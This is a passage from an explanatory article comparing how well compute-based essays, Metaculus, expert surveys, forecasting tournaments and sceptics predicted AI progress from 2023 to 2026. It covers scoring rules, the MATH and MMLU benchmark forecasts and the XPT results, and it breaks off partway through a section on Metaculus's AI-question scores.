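# Compute-based forecasts, Metaculus, expert surveys and sceptics: who predicted AI progress from 2023 to 2026 best

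## The forecasters and how their accuracy is measured

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, what they will cost to build, how people will use them, and when. The subject drew wide attention after 2022, when large language models (programs that learn from huge bodies of text by predicting the next word) improved faster than most researchers had expected. Four kinds of source have shaped the public argument since then: essays that extrapolate computing power, platforms that pool many people's forecasts, surveys of machine learning researchers, and sceptics. Many of their predictions for 2023 to 2026 can now be checked.

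### Four kinds of forecaster

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024, is an example of a compute-based forecast ("compute" means computing resources). It predicts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI has many definitions, and Aschenbrenner uses it to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he calls it "strikingly plausible" that such a system will exist by 2027, and says that believing this only requires believing that the straight lines on a graph will continue.

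Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can enter a probability for a question such as whether the US and China will be at war before 2035. It combines these forecasts by taking their median, giving more weight to recent entries. Each question has written criteria that staff later use to rule on what happened, and this ruling is called the question's resolution. Metaculus isn't strictly a market, and it rejects the name "forecasting market" in *Less Noise, More Truth*, though the term is a handy one for any public platform that pools forecasts. Metaculus users don't trade or stake anything, whereas on Kalshi or Polymarket people buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the probability.

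Expert surveys collect forecasts from the people who build AI systems. In 2016 and again in 2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach many different milestones. One milestone, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, was writing an essay for a high-school history class. The surveys also covered high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

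*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), separates sceptics who doubt current AI methods from those who doubt the predicted consequences. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed and checked it. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, is in the first group. He argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and can't plan. Gary Marcus goes further and doubts deep learning in general. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the second group, point to bottlenecks in deployment that could keep even very capable systems from changing the economy quickly. A year of large gains in test scores therefore counts against LeCun and Marcus much more than against Narayanan and Kapoor.

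In a forecasting tournament, an organiser puts the same questions to people from these different groups. Participants include superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, and domain experts, invited for their knowledge of the subject. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has an empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise should count for more in AI forecasts.

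### What each of them gains by being right

Tournament participants get a score and often money. Metaculus divides its prize pools according to forecasting performance, so careless forecasts can reduce a participant's winnings. But if the organiser compares each participant with the community's average, the overview *Scoring Rules* notes, people have a reason to answer only the questions where they think they know more than the community. Real-money markets have a different weakness, because someone with a large stake in AI companies might pay to move a thinly traded price.

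Survey respondents have no stake in whether their forecasts are right, so they have one less reason to exaggerate but also little reason to think hard. Their answers can then depend heavily on how a question is worded. When Grace's team asked about "full automation of labor" instead of HLMI, the median answer moved by 69 years.

Essayists have an incentive to make vivid, decisive forecasts, which attract more readers than hedged ones. Sceptics have the same incentive. Aschenbrenner also launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his essay, as The New Atlantis recounts in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The fund is probably partly a conflict of interest and partly a sign that he meant what he wrote.

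### From computing power to a forecast

A compute-based forecast starts from two growth rates. One is the growth of the computation that developers spend on training their largest models. The other is the growth of algorithmic efficiency: with better methods, developers reach the same performance with less computation. Multiplying the two gives the growth of effective compute, which treats better methods as if they were more computation. Forecasters count it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, because multiplication then turns into addition:

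$$\log_{10}(\text{growth of effective compute}) = \log_{10}(\text{growth of computation}) + \log_{10}(\text{growth of efficiency})$$

If computation and efficiency each grow by a factor of 3.2 a year, which is half an order of magnitude (OOM), effective compute grows tenfold a year and ten-thousandfold, or four OOMs, in four years. Aschenbrenner's annual rates are about the same, but his best guess for the four years after GPT-4 is higher, at roughly five OOMs.

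The forecast up to this point is arithmetic, but Aschenbrenner uses an analogy to estimate what a model with that much effective compute could do. He likens OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and its GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-schooler. He expects effective compute to grow by about as many orders of magnitude again by the end of 2027, and reasons that this should take models from the smart high-schooler to something like a PhD or a leading expert.

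This last step can't be calculated, because school ages have no units and nothing guarantees that equal increases in effective compute produce equal advances in maturity. A reader could accept every growth rate in the chapter and still conclude that the next five orders of magnitude will produce a model with a high-schooler's ability and much more knowledge. Aschenbrenner more or less concedes this, saying that the extrapolation works "roughly, qualitatively" and that the error bars are large.

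He calls the third ingredient unhobbling, meaning gains from letting a trained model use its abilities better, for example by reasoning at length or using tools. He admits that these gains are hard to put on the same scale as the other two. For long reasoning, he bases an estimate on the board game Hex, where about 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play made up for 1 OOM less in training. If something similar held for language models, four OOMs more thinking might be equivalent to about three OOMs more training, but a result from one board game is weak evidence for this.

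Other compute-based forecasts have the same gap between compute and abilities. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* used estimates of the human brain's computing capacity where Aschenbrenner uses school ages, and Sarma and colleagues object that the step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI is an assumption. A forecaster could avoid analogy by fitting a curve of test scores against effective compute, but the curve would predict only test scores, and someone would still have to judge what they imply about office work. It therefore makes sense to grade compute-based forecasts separately on their predictions of compute and of abilities.

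### Six measures

The examples from here to the end of the measures are invented, except where a name says otherwise.

Measuring a forecaster's accuracy starts with the probability she gave to what actually happened. For example, she might say there is a 30% chance that any model will score above 80% on a particular mathematics test by the end of the year. She gave the outcome 30% if a model does so, and 70% if none does. One such probability is weak evidence of accuracy, because things with a 30% chance happen often.

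A forecaster can give a whole distribution for a quantity, such as the best score at the end of the year. If she puts 90% of her probability below 75 and the best score turns out to be 75, the outcome fell at her 90th percentile. Over many questions, a good forecaster's percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If they cluster near 100, the forecaster keeps guessing too low. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, graded his own forecasts this way on two tests. Planned Obsolescence quotes his results as the 41st and 66th percentiles, both fairly near the middle.

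The Brier score is the mean squared gap between probabilities and outcomes, where $p_i$ is the forecast and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A forecaster gives three events probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20%, and only the first one happens. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, and the forecaster's score is their mean, about 0.14. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

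Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) also list the plain distance, which rewards lying. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. If she says 70%, her expected distance is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but if she says 100%, it is only 0.30. With squared gaps, where lower is also better, her expected score is 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if it favours the honest answer in this way.

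The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. In the three-event example those probabilities are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, their natural logarithms are −0.105, −0.916 and −0.223, and the mean is −0.415. According to Metaculus's *Scores FAQ*, a forecast of 100% on the correct outcome scores 0, and a forecast of 0% scores minus infinity. The logarithmic score distinguishes between extreme forecasts more sharply than the Brier score does. When an event happens that one forecaster had put at 1% and another at 0.1%, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores for this reason, as it wants good forecasts of rare, consequential events.

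Coverage measures how often results fall inside a forecaster's ranges. If she gives 80% intervals for ten quantities, about eight results should fall inside them. If only five do, her ranges look too narrow. A perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose stated confidence matches how often she is right, would get five or fewer inside about 3% of the time if the ten questions were independent. AI questions seldom are, since one strong new model can push up a dozen results at once. The direction of the misses also matters. If all five missed results are above her ranges, she underestimated them, whereas misses on both sides mean she was simply overconfident.

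For quantities that grow exponentially, error makes most sense as a ratio. If a forecaster predicts revenue of $10 billion and the company takes in $30 billion, her forecast was too low by a factor of three, or about half an order of magnitude (OOM). If revenue triples every year, her forecast was one year behind.

These figures mean little on their own, because everybody scores well on easy questions. A fair test compares a forecaster with another forecaster on the same questions, or with trend extrapolation, a baseline that continues the recent rate of change and adds no judgement.

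### What gets in the way of a fair comparison

The four kinds of forecaster made their predictions at different times. Grace's survey of mid-2022 came before ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Aschenbrenner's essay came after both, so a direct comparison of their accuracy partly reflects timing. It helps to ask how far each improved on the trend visible at the time. Metaculus forecasts also change from day to day. Metaculus averages scores over time, which rewards people who update promptly, but such an average is hard to compare with a single survey answer.

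The forecasts also took different forms. Tournaments collect probabilities, whereas an essay tells a story. Aschenbrenner wrote that by 2025/26 "these machines will outpace many college graduates". *Retrospective Book Review*, a newsletter essay from autumn 2025, finds this plainly true of homework and exams but ambiguous for everything else he meant by it. The reviewer also asks whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if the promised jump arrived by the end of 2027 but came entirely from unhobbling, one of his three drivers of progress, and leaves the question open. In that case, the capability forecast and part of the reasoning would be right, but there would be little new support for the claim about scaling up the underlying models.

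Forecasts written as stories are also unlikely to be right in every detail. If a story has ten independent steps that are each 80% likely, all ten will come true only about 11% of the time. Even an author who picks the most likely path should expect to be wrong somewhere. It would be harsh to grade that path as a set of confident predictions, but calling it "only a scenario" doesn't excuse every miss.

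Measured accuracy also depends on who chooses the questions. Essayists and sceptics choose their own and tend to pick what they feel surest about, and readers later remember their most striking lines, good or bad. Organisers also choose, and if they pick a test that today's models fail, scores have more room to rise than to fall. Metaculus drops questions from scoring when the outcome is unclear or a key assumption fails, which is fair to the participants but leaves gaps in the record. Planned Obsolescence observes that researchers rarely register predictions at all, so much of what they expected is lost.

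### Why revisions shouldn't be predictable

Forecasters change their minds, and the direction of the changes is evidence too. Suppose she gives an event 30% today and expects that, on average, she'll be at 50% next month. Then she already has grounds for 50%, and should say so now. Today's probability has to equal the average of next month's possible probabilities:

$$p_{\text{today}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p_{\text{next month}}\,\right]$$

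Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, and a report on it is due. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the report will raise her forecast to 60%, and a 60% chance that it will lower it to 10%. The average is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30, which matches her current forecast. If outsiders could reliably tell when her forecasts were about to rise, they could collect her 30% forecasts from just those moments and find that more than 30% of them came true, so she wouldn't be calibrated on those forecasts.

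The rule applies to the average revision, so most individual revisions can still go in the same direction. For example, when forecasters estimate whether a company will release a model by December, every quiet week lowers the probability a little, while an announcement would raise it close to 100%. Nearly all the revisions can therefore be downward without anyone having made a mistake. Similarly, if AGI had a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date would always be about 13 or 14 years away, moving a year later with each year that AGI didn't arrive. So forecasters aren't necessarily mistaken if they always place AGI some 15 to 25 years away, an old complaint that Sarma and colleagues cite.

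Recent revisions have mostly gone the other way, toward earlier dates, which is harder to justify. According to the same review, the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and the researchers' median for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. One exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests, but doesn't prove, that forecasters kept updating too little. They all watched the same few models come out, so the whole run may reflect one large surprise. Stronger evidence would be a forecaster who correctly predicted the direction of the revisions more than once.

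### Kinds of milestone

A forecaster can be good on one kind of milestone and poor on another. These are the kinds to compare:

- benchmark scores, meaning the share of a fixed set of test problems that the best model solves
- computing power, including the money and electricity that go into it
- the revenue of AI companies
- practical usefulness, for which researchers use measures such as the time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate) and AI R&D uplift (how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it)
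- risk and public concern: the harm that AI systems do or nearly do, and how much people worry about it

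## Benchmark forecasting tournaments from 2021 to 2025

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley paid for forecasts on four AI benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a full probability distribution for each score, so Steinhardt could check their confidence as well as their best guesses.

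Two of the four benchmarks test language models. MATH has free-response problems from high-school mathematics contests. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two test image and video recognition.

### A forecast of 12.7% and a result of 50.3%

When Hypermind's forecasters started, the best score on MATH was about 7%. Computer science undergraduates also found the problems hard, scoring between 40% and 90%, according to Planned Obsolescence. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. It reached 50.3%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU they expected 57% and the result was 68%, also far out in the tail of their distribution.

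Steinhardt would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters. In 2021 he found their forecasts for MATH surprisingly optimistic, and he believed most of his colleagues expected even less progress than he did. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model.

The forecasters guessed too high on a version of the image benchmark CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the classifier. They expected 70.4%, and the actual result was somewhat lower. The MATH miss was so large partly by coincidence, because Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the question closed. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Minerva raised the record from about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the question had closed a day earlier. Timing doesn't explain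 the MMLU miss in the same way, because the model that set the record there was already three months old.

### The second round, in 2023

On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. His group had first spent an hour looking at past rates of progress and at the methods that had made Minerva work. This gave a median of 71% for MATH, which he raised to 73% because the Metaculus crowd's forecast was 74%. His median for MMLU was 82%.

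The results were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were very similar but a little more optimistic. Steinhardt judged that the crowd had done slightly better than he had, because his larger error was on MMLU, where he had guessed too low.

Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August, four weeks longer than Steinhardt, and could read his forecasts first. Their median for MMLU in July was 72.5%. Steinhardt had pointed out in public that this looked too low, because combining the strengths of Minerva and another existing model, Chinchilla, would give about 74%. The result, 86.4%, was far outside their distribution. They did better than Steinhardt on MATH, with a narrower distribution that still contained the result, but this was the second year they had missed badly on MMLU.

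Two results near the middle of a forecaster's distribution are encouraging, but most results will also land there if his ranges are too wide. Steinhardt's range for MATH ran from 55% at the 10th percentile to 90% at the 90th. He had also moved his MATH forecast toward the crowd's, so the two were not independent. His group's original forecast of 71% was closer to the result.

The scores also depended on what the rules allowed. The record on MATH came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper by Lightman and colleagues, who trained GPT-4 further on worked solutions. The paper also had a method for choosing among many candidate answers that added about 10 points, but Steinhardt disqualified it because its training used data that the rules didn't permit. If he had counted it, the result would have been close to 80%, and he and Metaculus would have guessed low on both tests. A few weeks after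 the deadline, another group reported 84.3% with a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether that should count. One thought the rules banned calculators, but another could find no such rule in the Metaculus question.

Because Steinhardt had published his reasoning, he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He attributed the gain on MATH, about 18 points by his count, roughly as follows:

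- 8 points from training the model to write out its solutions in steps
- 5 points from GPT-4 being larger than Minerva
- 4 points from a better balance between the model's size and its training data
- 2 points from more training data
- minus 1 point from less training on mathematics in particular

These are guesses, since OpenAI had published little about how it built GPT-4. If they are roughly right, about 11 of the 18 points came from the growth in size and data that compute-based forecasts extrapolate. Steinhardt had listed most of these sources of improvement in advance, though he forgot that larger models usually get more data. He had correctly expected general scaling to contribute most on MMLU, but probably underestimated it a little.

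### Ranking the groups before all the results were in

The 2023 post also covered the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a much larger contest in which superforecasters and AI experts answered questions about MATH and MMLU in 2022. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, then the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, with Hypermind last.

He couldn't score the tournament directly, because he was writing in the summer of 2023 and it had asked about 2024 and 2030. He used the latest Metaculus forecast for 2024 in place of the result. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU, while the superforecasters' own forecasts implied 5% for each. The chances of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile were 15% and 30%. Both groups therefore looked overconfident that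 progress would be slow, the superforecasters more so.

This was a sensible way to compare the two groups, but it can't show whether Metaculus was better than either, since it treats Metaculus as correct. Metaculus ranks first because of its two good forecasts for 2023 and Steinhardt's general trust in it.

The order surprised Steinhardt, who a year earlier had thought, based on informal conversations, that researchers were even worse than forecasters at predicting benchmarks. The experts in the tournament wrote down probabilities and had a small financial incentive to get them right. Steinhardt suspects that the extra effort helped, and that researchers who register forecasts are better at forecasting than those who don't. Either explanation would be a reason to expect less accurate forecasts from experts who answer casually.

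Some later accounts treat the two rounds as one. Sarma and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, with results in the far right tail of their distributions. Steinhardt wrote this about the forecasts for 2022. A year later, Metaculus and the one expert who had published his forecasts in advance both did well on the same two tests.

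### What the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, with questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and half were domain experts. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with their fellow superforecasters or experts. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, the organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

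By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of these questions concerned AI benchmarks, counting the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students in which AI systems first reached gold-medal level in July 2025. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

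| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

On average, the experts gave the four outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Both groups underestimated progress on all four benchmarks, and the Olympiad result surprised them most. They thought a gold medal by the summer of 2025 was so unlikely that the typical participant in either group must have expected it later.

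### Why 65 to 1 is too much

The table supports the experts on every line, and multiplying the ratios seems to show by how much:

$$\frac{21.4}{9.3}\times\frac{25}{7.2}\times\frac{43.5}{20.1}\times\frac{8.6}{2.3}\approx 65$$

By this calculation, the four outcomes together were 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Someone who trusted both groups equally at first should now favour the experts on AI benchmarks by 65 to 1.

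But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the four outcomes were independent, and they clearly weren't. GPT-4 set the MMLU record in 2023, and a version of the same model set the MATH record. If the forecasters had treated the outcomes as independent, the experts would have given all four together a chance of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. It's hard to believe that anyone in the tournament thought the combination so unlikely. A superforecaster who learned that AI had far exceeded her forecast on MATH would surely have raised her forecast for the Olympiad.

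At the other extreme, one could treat the four outcomes as a single surprise about language models and count it once. The evidence would then favour the experts by 2.8 to 1, the geometric mean of the four ratios. The right figure is somewhere between 2.8 and 65, and probably much nearer to 2.8, because the tests have so much in common.

The ratios also depend on where the answer ranges begin and end, because a forecaster's probability for "the outcome" is the probability of a range of scores that contains it. Suppose one forecaster puts 10% on scores above 80, all of it between 80 and 90, and another puts 20% there, half of it above 90. The result is 92. If the range is "above 80", the second forecaster looks twice as good. If it is "above 90", the first forecaster gave the outcome no chance and the ratio is infinite. Wide ranges can therefore hide large differences between forecasters, and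 narrow ranges can exaggerate small ones. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY may likewise reflect a wider range rather than a better understanding of reading tests than of mathematics tests.

It still seems likely that the experts were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters. All four ratios support this, and they match the order that Steinhardt worked out two years before the Olympiad result. But even the experts gave a probability of only 8.6% to something that happened.

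### The other questions and the simple baselines

The experts' advantage disappears across the full set of 38 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

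Experts did worse than superforecasters most clearly on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

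In both fields, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. AI experts may know something about AI that generalists don't. Or people who work on a technology may tend to be optimistic about it, and AI is the field where the optimists happened to be right. Six questions are too few to show which explanation is correct. The second is a reason to be cautious about giving AI experts more weight on future questions just because they were more accurate on the four AI questions here.

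Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extrapolated the trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual participants. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

This result is humbling for forecasters, but we may not learn much about AI from it. The institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. For a question about whether a rare disaster will occur within two years, "no change" is usually a good answer. The published summary gives the baselines' results for the 38 questions together, so readers have to work out how they did on AI from the individual tests.

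A forecast of no change must have been wrong on all the AI questions. It would have kept the MATH score at its autumn 2022 level of about 50% and given an Olympiad gold medal almost no chance.

Trend extrapolation is harder to judge because its accuracy depends on the test and on which part of the test's history is used. Steinhardt tried it before the 2023 round. Scores on MATH had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, which he put at roughly 2.9 points a month. Continuing at that pace gives 85% for June 2023, well above the actual 69.6%, and more than 100% by the end of that year. But a trend drawn a few days before Minerva came out would have been almost flat and given a forecast not far above 7%, which was much too low.

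Progress on MMLU had been steadier. Steinhardt settled on a rate of about 1.2 points a month, which takes the record of 67.5% to about 82% a year later. This matches the median he reached after considering many other factors, and it is far closer to the result of 86.4% than Hypermind's median was. But choosing the rate took some judgement, because the same short history gives between 0.8 and 2.5 points a month depending on which earlier model one starts from, and so a forecast for 2023 of between 77% and over 95%. Extrapolation worked well for a benchmark with many past results and no sudden jumps, but it would have been a poor guide to MATH in the year when forecasters most needed one.

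### Accuracy and views on risk

The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their forecasts of long-term risks, including the risk that AI causes human extinction, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whom to believe about long-term risks, but it did not.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, above all about AI in the long run, and that neither side changed its mind much after four months of discussion. They also found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This limits what we can learn from checking near-term forecasts, because people who agree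 about the next few years can still disagree completely about the end of the century.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Minerva explains much of the forecasting error on MATH. The dataset's creators had warned that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and that new methods would be necessary. Google used such methods in Minerva. It trained the model on a large amount of technical writing, prompted it to reason step by step, and had it answer each problem many times, then took the most common answer. That last step alone added almost 17 points. Aschenbrenner later called much of this "unhobbling". A forecaster who looked only at how scores rose with model size could not have predicted these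 gains.

Minerva also complicates the comparison between experts and superforecasters. It appeared around when the tournament's first forecasts were due. In those forecasts, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, although Minerva had already scored 50%. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, but Steinhardt notes that they may have heard about Minerva in time. Part of their apparent advantage in judgement may therefore have come from hearing the news sooner.

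By October everyone had had months to hear about the 2022 MATH result, and at least one participant cited it as a warning against underestimating progress again. The superforecasters raised their forecasts a great deal, but their final forecasts were still lower than the experts', so the news can't explain the whole gap between the two groups.

Anchoring on current scores is another plausible cause. In a comment on Steinhardt's post, a participant in both contests recalled that Hypermind's website plotted the current value next to the question. He suspected that this lowered the forecasts of less informed participants. Hypermind's median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was only five points above the existing record. The same participant did not forecast on the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did, so the crowd's forecast did not include his knowledge.

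He also remembered that in the first round the website had limited how wide a distribution could be, so very uncertain forecasters couldn't express their full uncertainty. Without the limit, some results that landed "far outside" their ranges might have landed inside. This could matter for MMLU, where one forecaster thought there was a 40% chance that his own range would have included the result. For MATH, he thought removing the limit would have made no difference, as 50.3% would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile.

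Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, who used software without that limit. Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. So a better website and more motivated forecasters would have reduced the error but not eliminated it.

The tournament's forecasters may have guessed low on benchmarks partly because they expected spending on computing power to grow slowly. Planned Obsolescence pointed out in 2023 that both experts and superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. GPT-4 had probably cost around $60 million already, so they were allowing for a threefold increase at most. Forecasters who expect such slow growth have little reason to expect much larger models, so they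 will tend to guess low on every benchmark that improves with scale. The experts' spending forecasts started much higher than the superforecasters' but fell after the two groups talked.

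## Metaculus and other forecasting markets on AI questions

Metaculus did well on two questions about MATH and MMLU in 2023, but its record is weaker across all the AI questions it had resolved by then. The roughly 150 others covered subjects from chip prices to the number of papers in a research field.

### How a crowd forecast and a price form

Metaculus has published two forecasts for each question. One is the Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent entries. How far the extreme answers lie from the middle doesn't affect a median. If three people say 20%, 40% and 90%, the median is 40%, and it stays there if the third person goes up to 99%. The other forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, gives more weight to people who have been accurate before, then moves the result away from 50%, which forecasters call extremising. The idea is that each person has only part of the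 evidence, so their combined forecast tends to be too close to 50%. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5, for instance, turns 70% into 78%.

On a trading site the forecast is a price. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a trader who thinks the chance is 60% should be glad to buy at 45 cents. Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi post offers to buy or sell, and a trade happens when two offers match. Manifold uses play money called mana, and a formula there trades with anyone who turns up. In its simplest version, the formula manages a pool of $y$ Yes shares and $n$ No shares, keeps the product $yn$ constant, and sets

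$$\text{price of Yes} = \frac{n}{y+n}$$

Suppose the pool starts with 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares, so the price of Yes is 50%. A trader spends 25 mana, which adds 25 shares of each kind to the pool. She then takes out Yes shares until the number of Yes shares times the number of No shares is back at 10,000. She gets 45 Yes shares, leaving 80 Yes and 125 No in the pool, and the price rises to 125/205, or 61%.

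One rich and confident trader can move a market price a long way, but she can't do the same to a median forecast. If she is wrong, other traders can profit by moving the price back, but this works badly for distant events. Suppose a market resolves in four years, and a trader who thinks "No" is 92% likely can buy it at 88 cents. He expects to make about 4.5% in total, which is a poor return on money tied up for that long, so he'll probably leave the price where it is.

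### The AI Progress Tournament

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) used the Metaculus Prediction from the day each question closed to check whether the forecasts had been too high or too low.

The 69 questions together showed no bias, but the separate categories did:

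- On benchmark scores, the forecasts were too low.
- On computing power, such as the performance per dollar of the best graphics chips (GPUs), they were too high.
- On the number of papers in various fields of machine learning, they were also too high.
- On economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, they were slightly too high, but by no more than chance could explain.

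Prieto is wary of concluding that AI improves on tests faster than people expect while its effects elsewhere arrive more slowly, and I think the questions justify his caution. Several concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, some without any GPUs. Paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Pandemic shortages and cryptocurrency mining had also sharply raised GPU prices, which lowered performance per dollar for reasons unrelated to AI.

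The computing questions also measured something other than the computation developers use to train their largest models. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated the cost of training runs, which doesn't contradict the overestimates for supercomputers. Neither result in Prieto's analysis is a strong test of compute-based forecasts.

Accuracy in the tournament was poor. Prieto used a version of the logarithmic score that gives 0 for spreading probability evenly over the whole range of answers, and more for doing better. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. If these are base-2 logarithms, forecasters typically gave the right answer about 1.6 times as much probability as an even spread would, compared with 4.5 times across the site.

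About 30% of the tournament forecasts scored below zero, meaning they did worse than an even spread across the possible outcomes. This is less bad than it sounds, because even someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice will do worse than an even spread on the third of throws that give unlikely totals. Many of the tournament questions also closed a year or more before the answer was known, which is unusual on Metaculus and makes them harder, although Prieto found no sign within the tournament that a longer wait lowered the score.

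The errors were also large. When a forecast was too high, the result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, four times as many results would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

An earlier Metaculus series, from 2019 and 2020, used a hand-picked group of strong forecasters and AI safety experts. They averaged 1.77 on numerical questions, far better than the tournament's 0.70. Perhaps choosing the right people helps more than offering prizes, but only 11 of the earlier series' numerical questions had resolved, and they may have been easier.

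### Is a Brier score of 0.207 close to chance?

In March 2023 an independent analyst reported that the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on questions in Metaculus's "artificial intelligence" category, against 0.126 across the site. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so he called the AI forecasts close to random. Staff at Metaculus replied with a larger set of 64 yes/no questions and 88 numerical ones. Lower is better for both scores here:

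| | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (Brier) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| Numerical questions (CRPS) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The CRPS, or continuous ranked probability score, extends the Brier score to quantities. It treats a forecast as a long series of yes/no forecasts ("will the result be at most 10? at most 11?") and averages their Brier scores. With the range of answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

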